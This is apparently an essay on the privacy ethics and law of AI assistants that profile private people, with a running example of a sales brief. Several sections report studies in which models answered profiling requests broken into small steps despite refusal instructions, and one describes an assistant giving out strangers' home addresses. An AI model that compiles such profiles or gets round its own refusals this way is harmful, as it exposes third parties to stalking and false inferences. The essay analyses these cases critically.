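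The official proposal still contained a narrower definition of personal data, under which information could stop being personal for a company unlikely to be able to identify the individual. This would have made it unclear whether pseudonymous forum posts counted as personal data, since an assistant that can identify the writers makes them identifiable. National governments rejected the change. They agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data.

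Most of the argument about AI has concerned training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the governments would let companies cite legitimate interest as the basis for training AI on personal data, while giving people a right to object. But ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a proposed article that covers the operation of AI systems as well as their development. If it passes, providers will find it easier to justify running an assistant. It shouldn't excuse Maya's employer from justifying the brief, though. Bird & Bird's *the data omnibus* notes that, under the training provision, a company would still have to show that the processing is justified and weigh it against people's interests.

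None of this is law yet, so Okafor still has the rights he had before. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 changes proposed by the Parliament's members on the GDPR and online privacy alone.

### The United States

If Maya and Okafor lived in the United States, her brief would raise far fewer legal problems. The country has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its law regulates particular uses of information but, apart from some court decisions on the "practical obscurity" of scattered records, mostly leaves people free to use what they can lawfully find.

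The most important of these laws for research on people is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It covers reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life, not just their credit, when a company supplies them for decisions about jobs, rented homes, insurance or loans. The company must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". An employer that buys such a report must get the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must also give them a copy and a summary of their rights, so that they can dispute it.

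These are some of the protections Okafor would want, but they apply only if the report comes from a "consumer reporting agency", a business that regularly compiles such information for others. A manager who types an applicant's name into a search engine is not using one, and a manager who asks a general-purpose assistant probably isn't either, although the assistant does much of what an agency does. It is less clear whether a product built to screen applicants counts. In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold AI, a hiring software company, arguing that its assessments of candidates were consumer reports.

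Disclaimers don't always protect a supplier of personal information. Spokeo, a website that compiled personal profiles from public and commercial sources, told customers not to use the profiles for hiring but had marketed them to recruiters. It paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint. An AI provider that forbids employment screening in its terms but advertises its assistant to recruiters could face the same complaint.

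Maya's brief falls outside the act because she isn't deciding whether to hire Okafor or rent him a flat. State privacy laws don't help him much either. Most of them exclude people acting in a commercial or employment role, so they don't protect a purchasing manager at work. California's law does cover business contacts, but it applies only to businesses above certain thresholds and excludes "publicly available" information, which includes government records and anything the business reasonably believes the person made available to the general public. The divorce record and the cycling account would both be excluded.

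The law may treat inferences differently. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company's inferences about a consumer can be personal information even if the company drew them from public sources. On that reading, Okafor could demand to see the guess about his finances but not the divorce record behind it.

He could also try to have data brokers delete his address. Under California's Delete Act, residents can send one deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website, which opened in January 2026. Brokers had to start acting on the requests that August. This is easier than writing to hundreds of companies, and it can remove the address before any assistant searches for it. But brokers may keep what the law counts as publicly available, which can include an address from property records, and people outside California can't use the site.

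### Rights that are hard to use

European law gives Okafor many more rights, but he can use most of them only if he knows about the brief. He is supposed to learn about it from the notice required by Article 14. Most buyers would be surprised if a seller began a first meeting by handing them a data protection notice, and sellers who skip it run little risk, because a buyer who doesn't know about the brief has no reason to complain.

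He could go to the provider instead. In a notice for people who aren't registered users, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may handle their data when it searches the web. They can ask to see, correct or delete their data, or object to its use. The company warns that it can't guarantee the accuracy of Claude's answers and may be unable to correct them. It also promises not to use personal information in its training material to build profiles of people, but that promise doesn't cover a customer who asks Claude to profile someone. If the customer is a business, Anthropic's privacy policy refers people to the business's own policy, so Okafor would have to guess which of the companies he deals with had looked him up.

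Even a successful complaint may not achieve much. The German applicant won €1,000 after two rounds of appeal, and an employer with a large hiring budget could treat that as a routine expense. Regulators can impose much larger fines, but they have little reason to pursue a single sales brief. The harm becomes serious only when thousands of sellers do the same thing, and a regulator couldn't see that from any one complaint.

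The courts have also not settled some of the questions that matter most to developers, such as who is responsible when an assistant chooses its own searches and how much a provider must do to stop a customer from using its product unlawfully.

### Three users and their duties

The table compares the people in Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, assuming that each asks an assistant to research someone.

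| User | In the European Union | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A private person before a date | Usually none under the GDPR, as long as the search stays private. Publishing the results can end the exemption. The provider keeps its own duties. | None under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Laws against stalking and harassment still apply. |
| A salesperson before a meeting | The employer is normally the controller. It needs a legitimate interest, may collect only what is necessary, must tell the buyer by the first contact or within a month, and must keep the data accurate. It should stay away from health data. | Few. The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover sales. California's law may cover inferences but excludes most public facts. |
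| An employer before hiring | The salesperson's employer's duties apply here too, along with national employment law. The employer needs specific legal authority to use criminal records, and should give applicants a chance to respond to what it finds. | If it buys a report, it must get written permission and share the report before rejecting anyone because of it. If it searches by itself, these rules don't apply, but discrimination law does. |

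Data protection law places the fewest duties on private individuals. That is right for a woman checking whether her date has a record of violence, but a former spouse who wants Okafor's home address is also a private individual, so the law restricts that search just as little. Criminal law might apply, but usually only after the former spouse has done something with the address.

European law is stricter than ordinary morality in other respects. Maya's employer has to notify Okafor that she has read the staff page, although he would hardly feel wronged if it didn't. The professional standards that lawyers and investigators follow probably don't require her to mention it. Lindqvist, a church volunteer, broke the law by publishing some friendly web pages, at a time when few people would have thought she needed a legal basis to do so.

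A company can also meet the law's formal requirements and still treat someone badly. Maya's employer could write a careful assessment, conclude that its interest in Okafor's finances outweighs his own, and send him a notice that he never reads. Even if its lawyers persuaded a regulator, Maya would still go into the meeting with a reason to think Okafor could be bought.

The law also varies from place to place. A brief about Okafor that his employer's lawyers could challenge in Dublin might be lawful in Ohio, though he has as much to lose from it in either place. A developer that relied on the law alone would have to make its assistant treat Europeans and Americans differently. It would also have to explain to the Americans why the assistant was allowed to draw conclusions about their health from posts they wrote under another name.

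## Does combining public facts do harm that the separate facts do not?

On the loyalty view, Maya may read each public page about Okafor, so a brief that combines them can't wrong him. Supporters of the other views reply that combining facts changes what a reader can know about a person and do to them, even if each fact was harmless on its own.

Combining public facts can identify a person whom none of those facts would identify alone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's estimate that a postcode, a gender and a date of birth together single out 87% of Americans, even though thousands of people share each detail.

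But the brief could make Okafor easier to learn about without leaving him worse off. Showing that it harms him would require evidence that people in his position object to such profiles or, better, that the profiles have harmed them. Researchers have plenty of evidence about what assistants can find, some about what people object to, and rather little about who is harmed.

### Practical obscurity

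American courts faced this question long before AI assistants existed. A CBS correspondent and a press freedom group asked the FBI for its rap sheet on Charles Medico, which would list any arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The journalists wanted only entries already on the public record, and an appeals court sided with them.

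The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), holding that Medico had a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of his record. Anyone could have looked for the entries in courthouses and police stations around the country, but a summary on one computer would have spared them the search. In *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the U.S. Department of Justice relayed to other agencies the Court's argument that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the entries if they had really been freely available.

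This precedent supports Okafor less than it first seems. It limited what a government agency could release under the Freedom of Information Act, but CBS could still send someone to the courthouses to look for the records. The Court also told agencies to ignore who was asking and why. Under that rule, Maya would get the same answer as a journalist investigating kickbacks, although their requests would be very different under contextual integrity.

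Daniel Solove, a law professor, developed the idea into a general account. In *Access and Aggregation* (2002), he argues that privacy is an expectation that information will be accessible only to a limited degree, so people can have a privacy interest even in a public fact. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), he treats aggregation as a distinct problem. He explains that combined information "can reveal new facts about a person" which that person never expected anyone to know, in a passage quoted in a summary of the article by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group.

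Solove separates aggregation from increased accessibility, which makes an existing fact easier to reach, and from identification, which connects information to a particular person. The Okafor brief involves all three. A data broker already had his full address, so the assistant only made it more accessible. The assistant also identified him, perhaps wrongly, as the writer in the patient forum. The claim that he is short of money is the clearest product of aggregation, because nobody had recorded it.

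Not everyone accepts that people have a right to stay obscure. Ryan Calo's *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* quotes the judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 1978 that "at some point nondisclosure becomes fraud". Posner's point is fair when applied to a supplier's accusation of kickbacks, since Okafor would gain by hiding it from people he does business with. But he does not seem to defraud anyone by not mentioning an illness to a software seller.

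According to a Brookings essay, much of this material is trivial until someone combines it, but "privacy" has become a poor word for the wrong because so many of the records concern things people did in public. The essay may be right about the word, since at least part of Okafor's complaint about the guess at his finances is that it is unfair to him.

### Profiling for Pennies

Obscurity protects people only while researching them is expensive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the current cost in *Profiling for Pennies*. They picked 30 people at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference, obtained their consent, and gave several AI systems each person's name and main affiliation, which is roughly what Maya gave her assistant.

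They also built their own tool, which searches in up to five rounds and uses what it has found to plan the next round. It reads images as well as text and revises the profile when sources disagree. Human checkers then reviewed the facts.

The tool, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. The human experts found about 15, all correct. These experts were three doctoral students in computer science, so the comparison doesn't show that the tool would beat a professional investigator.

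The accuracy figure also looks better than it is. If 7% of 96 facts are wrong, each profile contains six or seven false statements about a real person, whereas the students made none. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the tool found about 101 facts per person, but only 79% were correct, leaving about 21 errors.

Ordinary assistants did much worse than the tool. The best of them, GPT-4o with web search and extra reasoning, found about nine facts, fewer than the students did, with 92% accuracy. Meta AI's research mode returned about 18 facts, but fewer than 1% were right.

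In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report that the tool achieves over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for less than $3. In their results table, the $3 figure comes from the run with 96 facts, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it took about 21 minutes per person, slightly longer than the students' 18. The run with GPT-4o took just over five minutes and found about 70 facts at 92% accuracy.

The ten-minute claim fits a second study better. Chen and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, ran the tool with GPT-4.1, and asked the volunteers to check the results. The tool took about six minutes per person and found 68 facts, of which the volunteers confirmed 92%, although only 70% of its links were correct. The discrepancy in timing matters little in practice, because 21 minutes of computing costs far less than 18 minutes of a doctoral student's time.

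The choice of conference authors matters more, because academics have staff pages, publication lists and professional profiles. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, as something close to a worst case. The tool mostly found accomplishments and online accounts. It found facts about health with only one of the four models tested, and facts about finances with only two.

In a separate survey, people rated the sensitivity of health and finances 7 out of 7, and accomplishments 3.1. So the tool was best at finding some of the facts people consider least sensitive. Okafor's brief, which included an illness and money troubles, would have been an unusual result.

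It would have been possible, though. Starting from one volunteer's homepage, the tool found a social media account about hobbies. It used the times and places of posts about cafes and restaurants to work out the person's weekly commute, the location of their family home, and roughly how wealthy they were. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked. No single post had revealed any of this. The guess about wealth was much like the guess about Okafor, but it was correct.

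### Which systems refused

Chen and colleagues counted how many of the 30 people each system declined to research. The table gives each count as a share, with a dash where they report no test.

| Model or product | No web search | Web search | Search and reasoning | Research mode | Chen and colleagues' tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | – | – | 3% |
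| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Qwen3 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Perplexity | – | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Meta AI | – | – | – | 0% | – |

The models refused most often when they had no web search. Hardly any of the facts they produced without it were correct, so these refusals protected almost nobody. With search, the ordinary assistants complied every time, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro in research mode.

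Gemini 2.5 Pro had the oddest results. It refused everyone in research mode, one person in 30 inside the tool, and nobody when searching with reasoning. The refusals most likely depended on how the request reached the model. The tool splits the work into small steps, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, and none of these looks much like profiling a stranger. Chen and colleagues didn't examine whether any refusal followed a written rule.

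The researchers also tried to make the models refuse by instructing them not to identify or profile private individuals, but this had no effect at almost every step. The highest refusal rate was about 7%, for GPT-4o at the reasoning stage. Planting false facts and instructions on the person's own web page to confuse the tool worked less than 1% of the time. A person in Okafor's position could therefore have done little to defend himself against this tool except take pages down.

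The test used models from 2025, several generations behind those on sale in late 2026, and didn't include Anthropic's Claude. Its refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of how current assistants behave. Current models would probably find more facts than those tested, since models have become much better at searching.

### Putting a name to an anonymous writer

The forum post raises a harder problem, because its writer used a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents can identify pseudonymous writers. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

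"Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs" concludes that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for people who write under pseudonyms. It argues that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but far more cheaply. It also concedes that its test was easier than most real cases, because the people in it had linked to their LinkedIn profiles and so weren't trying very hard to hide.

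Maya's assistant worked in the other direction, starting with a known man and finding a post that might be his. Lermen and colleagues tested this too, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were right, their system found 54% of the accounts. An older statistical method found almost none.

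Every person in that experiment had an account to find, but Okafor may never have posted in a patient forum. Suppose the same system looked for the forum accounts of 1,000 hospital purchasing managers, of whom only 50 had one. It would find about 27 of those accounts. If it guessed wrong at the same rate as in the experiment, about six in every hundred searches, it would also attribute a stranger's posts to about 60 managers. About two in three of its identifications would then be false.

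How much the person has written also matters. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the comments of Reddit users who discussed films into separate profiles and tried to match them up again. With the same 90% tuning, they matched 48% of users who mentioned ten or more of the same films in both profiles, but only 3% of those with one film in common. A single post that mentions cycling and a purchasing job gives an assistant very little to go on, much less than years of posts would.

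Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, studied interviews instead of forum accounts. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing identifying details. Wen and Li had models try to name the speakers, and accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four attempts. This produced 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the speakers' real names, so even a name that came up repeatedly could be wrong.

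To get round this, Wen and Li had a model write 822 fictional interviews with real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, then removed the names. The five best of 15 set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the speakers. Among the answers that a model had marked as confident, the six strongest set-ups were right 89% to 97% of the time.

This is a more useful warning for Okafor than the overall rate, because someone researching thousands of people could keep the confident answers and discard the rest. The models identified about half the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's field, employer and publications together point to one person. All 822 people had publicised themselves, so the rates for the general population are likely to be lower.

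Removing names from the text gave limited protection. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. At least one model still solved 85% of them. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

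An instruction not to identify anyone worked best, bringing the average down to 22%. A similar instruction worked much less well for Chen and colleagues, perhaps because here the task was more plainly to name someone. But the instruction changed what the models disclosed more than what they collected. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro never correctly named anyone under the instruction, but it had retrieved the right name for 62% of the speakers, and it usually described the person in detail. Okafor would be little better off if a brief left out his name and said only that a cyclist who buys supplies for his hospital had a chronic illness.

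Restricting web search would not fully prevent identification either. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified 15% to 28% of the speakers without searching the web.

### What people object to

A feeling can itself be a harm. Calo distinguishes subjective privacy harm, the discomfort of believing that someone is watching you, from objective harm, in which someone uses information against you. The surveys are relevant to subjective harm.

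Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people about six situations, including dating, dealings with neighbours and a company researching a client. For each situation, they rated how invasive it would be for a stranger to find facts stated outright, to infer facts from a single source, and to combine many sources into new conclusions. They rated combining sources as the most invasive in every situation.

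When Chen and colleagues asked whether systematically profiling someone from public information invades their privacy, answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion". Many people apparently dislike the finished profile but aren't sure that making it was wrong. This fits the idea that Maya's assistant may read more than it passes on, but it may also just show that people find the abstract question confusing.

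The survey is small, and most respondents were men recruited through university mailing lists and academic networks. Its gender percentages fit 55 respondents better than 60. It also asked about imagined strangers, whereas the 30 volunteers in the second study had seen their own profiles. Three quarters of these volunteers found something others had published without their consent. All of them felt the information was out of their control, but 80% were glad they had the check. Some then got pages about themselves taken down with help from Chen and colleagues.

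In *Privacy Interests in Public Records* (2017), Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum tested people's attitudes to the use of facts found in government records, such as marital status, property ownership and criminal history. They showed people short scenarios that varied at random in who wanted a fact, what the fact was and where it came from. People's judgements depended on all of these details, and they tended to disapprove when the information came from a data broker, even though it was public. The results support Nissenbaum's own theory, so more tests by people with no stake in it would be useful.

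Those scenarios concerned one fact at a time, so they show that "it was public" doesn't settle the matter for most people, but not that combining facts makes it worse. The evidence for that comes mainly from the 60-person survey.

Okafor's discomfort is also an awkward basis for a complaint, because the brief can't upset him if he never finds out about it. In that case, either the brief wrongs him in a way that doesn't depend on his feelings, as contextual integrity holds, or the objection must be to what Maya does with it.

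### Home addresses

American courts have often looked for that kind of concrete damage. Calo cites an appeals court ruling that the loss of personal information in the case before it affected neither liberty nor property. The clearest way for research to lead to something worse than embarrassment is by giving a home address to someone who would misuse it.

Assistants have given out private contact details. Chen and colleagues describe reports that an AI application in China, given a name and a university, revealed someone's social media ID even though the original post had been deleted, and that similar searches sometimes returned phone numbers. When they gave only usernames to the assistants built into large social platforms, most of the assistants produced fairly complete profiles, and one included partial phone numbers and email addresses. They reported the problem to the platforms, but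 only one indicated that it would take further action.

In one report that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a user complained that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, had worked out their town from their internet connection and kept mentioning it. That is unsettling, but it involves only the user's own town. In December 2025, reporters at the technology news site Futurism tested something closer to Okafor's case. They gave Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them and an outdated one for several more.

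These cases show that an assistant can give a stranger's address to anyone who asks. Nobody seems to have counted how often someone then goes to that address. The danger is still plausible, because a violent former partner needs only the address from the search.

An address is also dangerous by itself. The former partner doesn't need to know about Okafor's cycling or his job. The harm comes from easy access to one fact, so a limit on combining facts wouldn't prevent it. The same is true of some documented harms. The German applicant lost his chance at the job because of one conviction, and Sunil Tripathi's family suffered because strangers matched one photograph to the wrong man.

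Combining public facts does harm that the separate facts don't when it leads to a conclusion that is false or that nobody can check, like the guess about Okafor's finances. Chen and colleagues counted the false facts in their profiles but didn't study what happened to people as a result.

### Whether personal details make persuasion stronger

Maya wants the brief to help her sell to Okafor, and a seller who knows more about a buyer might be able to push him into a worse deal. That would be an objective harm in Calo's sense, and researchers can test part of this claim.

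In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people held short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic details about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. With those details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant towards its side. Without them, its lead over humans was too small to rule out chance. Human opponents gained no clear benefit from the same details, so a seller who reads a brief about someone and then does the talking herself may gain little persuasive power from it.

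*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger study, found the opposite. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models, and tailoring the conversation to the person added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect on average. Training a model to be persuasive, or telling it to use plenty of facts, had a much larger effect.

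The larger study deserves more weight on whether personalisation helps in general. But both studies concerned political and social questions, and the personal details came from the participants themselves. Neither tested what happens when a seller knows about a buyer's divorce or illness.

Chen and colleagues came nearer to that in a small test with their 30 volunteers. They used each person's profile to write job suggestions, product recommendations and headlines, and mixed these with versions written without it. The volunteers, who didn't know which were which, preferred the tailored versions 87% to 90% of the time. They still preferred the tailored versions 70% to 80% of the time when the alternatives came from an ordinary assistant that could search and reason.

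But people were choosing what appealed to them, and a job suggestion that suits someone may be a better one. Nobody in the test bought anything or agreed to something they later regretted. If Maya's pitch addressed what Okafor said about software bids in his conference talk, he would probably prefer it too, and the hospital might be better off.

None of these experiments measures the more worrying possibility, that a false belief about Okafor's finances leads Maya to offer him a favour.

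## Fixed rule or case-by-case judgement: how developers write the norm

Companies that make AI assistants have to decide what an assistant may tell Maya without waiting for better evidence of harm, because people already ask for briefs like hers. Some publish their decisions in a behaviour specification, a written account of how the company wants its model to act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is its constitution. OpenAI has written a rule with examples for information about other people, while Anthropic mostly gives Claude a list of factors to weigh.

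### OpenAI's rule

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) makes privacy one of its "root" rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override. The model must refuse to give out people's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". OpenAI rejects the loyalty view's main argument, that Maya may have whatever she could have found herself.

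OpenAI says only that what counts as "private or sensitive" depends partly on context, so much of the meaning comes from its examples. In one, someone in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email. The model should give contact details for the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. If the user then asks for her personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer to help them reach her through official channels.

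Another user wants a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas. The agents are not public figures, but they advertise their phone numbers so that clients will call. The model should give the user the numbers, and OpenAI again marks a refusal as a violation.

The Acme example is closest to Maya's request. A user wants to propose a partnership to Acme and asks for a list of everyone who works there, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details and suggest another way to start the conversation. OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a violation here too. In another reply marked as a violation, the model plans to take names from LinkedIn, guess email addresses, send test messages to see which ones bounce, and look up homes on a property map. The rule's wording covers only what the model tells the user, and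 the model hasn't disclosed any addresses yet in this reply, so OpenAI apparently objects to the collection as well.

Going by these examples, Maya's assistant could report Okafor's job history and his conference talk but not his home address. The illness is plainly sensitive. The divorce probably counts as private too, even though the court records are open. The examples don't help much with the cycling account, which he left public, or with the guess that he is short of money, because none of them involves an inference.

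Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many examples in a later version have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The same is true of the Acme example, since few people need guidance on whether to hand over a stranger's credit card number.

OpenAI puts sensitive personal data in the same category as instructions for making weapons, and allows no "good cause" exception. Suppose a woman wants to know whether her date has ever been convicted of violence. If his conviction is private information, her reason for asking makes no difference. She would have to argue that a conviction for violence isn't private in the context of a first date, so even a rule with no exceptions requires someone to judge what it covers.

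### Files the user already has

The one exception covers material that users supply themselves. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should make it. The user already has the phone numbers, so rearranging them adds very little risk. The model may not fill in missing details or use a link from the user to fetch more restricted material.

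Suppose one of Maya's colleagues had saved notes about Okafor's divorce in the sales team's folder. If Maya uploaded them, the assistant could summarise them, but it couldn't go to the court's website for the rest.

The reasoning works well for a single directory. It is weaker if Maya uploads five files and asks what they show about Okafor when combined, because the answer may contain information she didn't already have. OpenAI bars the model from inferring missing parts of restricted material, which would presumably stop it from naming the author of a forum post that Maya had pasted in. But OpenAI also allows the model to "analyze" what users supply, and the line between analysis and inference isn't clear.

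### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since, most extensively on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is organised around five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. This description of care is consistent with contextual integrity.

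OpenAI still relies on rules, however. Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new texts, finds that OpenAI still emphasises principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character. He thinks the contrast has widened, if anything. He reports that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root rules now stresses the exposure of private personal information. He considers this a change for the worse because it puts less emphasis on physical harm. Privacy therefore seems at least as firmly protected as before.

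Another change may slightly weaken Okafor's position. In the 2025 text, a root rule on side effects required the model to prefer approaches that disrupt other people, including "non-users", as little as possible. OpenAI has now moved that rule to a level where users can explicitly override it.

Okafor can't rely on either version to describe what Maya's assistant will do. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes that OpenAI admits its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

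### Anthropic's appeal to judgement

In the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, the passage that seems most relevant to Okafor is about non-principals, whom Claude is meant to treat honestly and considerately. But Askell and colleagues were thinking of people in the conversation, such as someone the user is talking to with Claude as interpreter. Claude never says anything to Okafor, so it has no opportunity to lie to him or be polite to him.

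The part of the constitution on avoiding harm fits his case better, because it also covers people outside the conversation. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a building contractor who gives clients what they want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. They list privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, along with access to information and people's autonomy, among the values Claude should weigh, without ranking them. Claude should also consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, whether the affected person consented, how vulnerable that person is, and how much difference Claude's help makes.

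Most of these considerations weigh against linking Okafor to the patient forum. He hasn't consented, the writer is ill, and Maya can't forget what she has read.

The two documents differ on the last consideration, which is whether the information is freely available. Askell and colleagues treat free availability as a reason to worry less about providing information, since Claude adds little. OpenAI instructs the model to ignore availability. The documents therefore favour different answers on the divorce record. They should agree on the forum post, because although anyone can read it, nobody has published the claim that Okafor wrote it, and Claude would be contributing almost the whole discovery.

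Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions. Maya asked for everything but never mentioned court records, so searching them would be largely Claude's own decision. Claude also bears more responsibility for harm it causes directly than for harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. It would be responsible for falsely stating in the brief that Okafor is ill, but most of the blame would be Maya's if she read an accurate brief and offered him a bribe.

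The constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to build biological weapons, and none of them protects a private person from research. It has a firmer rule for users' privacy, which is that a business that deploys Claude can't have it collect their data illegally. In the Model Spec, one of OpenAI's highest commitments likewise concerns people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". Both protections cover Maya but not Okafor, who doesn't interact with Maya's assistant.

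### Rules for customers

Companies also publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's October 2025 policy banned users from aggregating, monitoring or profiling other people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Anthropic's policy from the same autumn banned collecting private information, such as health data or unlisted contact details, without permission. Google prohibits using its generative AI to track or monitor people without their consent, and xAI tells users not to violate anyone's privacy.

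Taken literally, OpenAI's policy would forbid much of what Maya asked for. But a usage policy mostly works after the fact, when the company notices a violation and suspends the account. OpenAI explains that many abuses are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on what people do with an answer. A ban on misuse also does little to protect the people being researched if the assistant itself doesn't follow it. xAI's policy was already in force when Grok gave Futurism's reporters the current home addresses of ten private people.

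### A purpose the assistant can't check

Whether research is acceptable depends heavily on its purpose. A sales meeting justifies reading the staff page, and a first date may justify checking for violent crimes, but a wish to frighten a former spouse doesn't justify any research. The assistant sees only the text of a request, though, and Okafor's former spouse could send it exactly the same request as Maya.

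OpenAI deals with this problem in a passage on illicit behaviour. If the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intentions and help. It must never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, if someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should calculate it, and OpenAI marks the question "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" as a violation. But the model must take account of bad intentions that users reveal, so it should refuse the same request if the user has already mentioned buying explosives.

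OpenAI doesn't explain the ban in that passage, and a conscientious librarian or detective might well ask why someone wants the information, but some invented numbers suggest a good reason for the ban. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for a private person's home address, and ten of them want to hurt or frighten that person. The assistant asks everyone why they want it. The 990 harmless users all give a good reason, and so do eight of the dangerous ones, because good reasons are easy to make up. The assistant has questioned 990 people who did nothing wrong, and the share of dangerous people among those who get the address has fallen only from 1% to 0.8%. It will return to 1% once people learn which answers work.

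Askell and colleagues suggest a better approach. Claude can rarely verify what users say about themselves, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which response would be best for the whole group. With the numbers above, giving out the address is worthwhile only if one dangerous disclosure does less harm than 99 harmless ones do good. Most of the harmless users could ask the person for the address or write to them at work, so a refusal would only inconvenience them. A violent visitor is far worse than 99 such inconveniences, so the assistant should always decline, whatever the user says.

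The same method gives the opposite answer for Okafor's job history. Even if half the people asking were merely nosy, they would do him almost no harm by learning that he has worked in purchasing for eleven years.

The assistant doesn't always need to know a user's purpose. It can decide in advance how to handle facts at either extreme, but those in between, such as criminal convictions and lawsuits, are difficult. The method also depends on guesses about who is asking. Nobody knows whether the share of dangerous users is ten in a thousand or one in a million, and it surely changes with the wording of the request. People who ask "Where has she moved to?" are probably a more worrying group than people who ask "Who runs purchasing at this hospital?"

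### What the assistant can do besides refuse

Refusing to research Okafor at all would protect him from this assistant, but it would also deny Maya the conference talk, which he gave partly for people like her. OpenAI has been moving away from flat refusals. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 it adopted "safe completion", which is meant to make responses more helpful and open when a request comes close to a safety limit. Under the constitution, Claude can likewise help with part of a task.

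Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant may not ask Maya why she wants the information in order to judge whether she deserves it, but it may ask what she hopes to learn. In the mayor example, the model invites the user to explain why they want to get in touch so that it can suggest the right office. Asking "What is the meeting about?" would likewise help the assistant write a better brief, so an honest user loses little by answering.

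A question like this naturally narrows the search. OpenAI compares an assistant on a long task to a consulting firm that agrees on the scope of its work with a client. It also asks the model to consider the likely preferences of third parties when interpreting an instruction. When someone asks for "everything" the night before a sales meeting, they probably mean everything useful for the meeting. If Maya does want Okafor's medical history, she can ask for it, and the assistant can decline openly.

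Another advantage of narrowing is that users gain little by lying. If Okafor's former spouse claims to be preparing for a sales meeting and the assistant believes it, they get his job history and his views on software bids but not his new address.

This doesn't work if the false story would justify sharing sensitive information. Someone who claims to be going on a date with Okafor could learn about any criminal record he has. A well-meaning user may also give too narrow a purpose. Maya might say "a sales meeting" without thinking of kickbacks, and the assistant would leave out a lawsuit she would want to know about.

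For that reason the assistant should also tell Maya where it didn't look. It could note in the brief that it covered Okafor's published professional life and the hospital's announcements but didn't search court records. She can then ask for a search of supplier lawsuits or do one herself.

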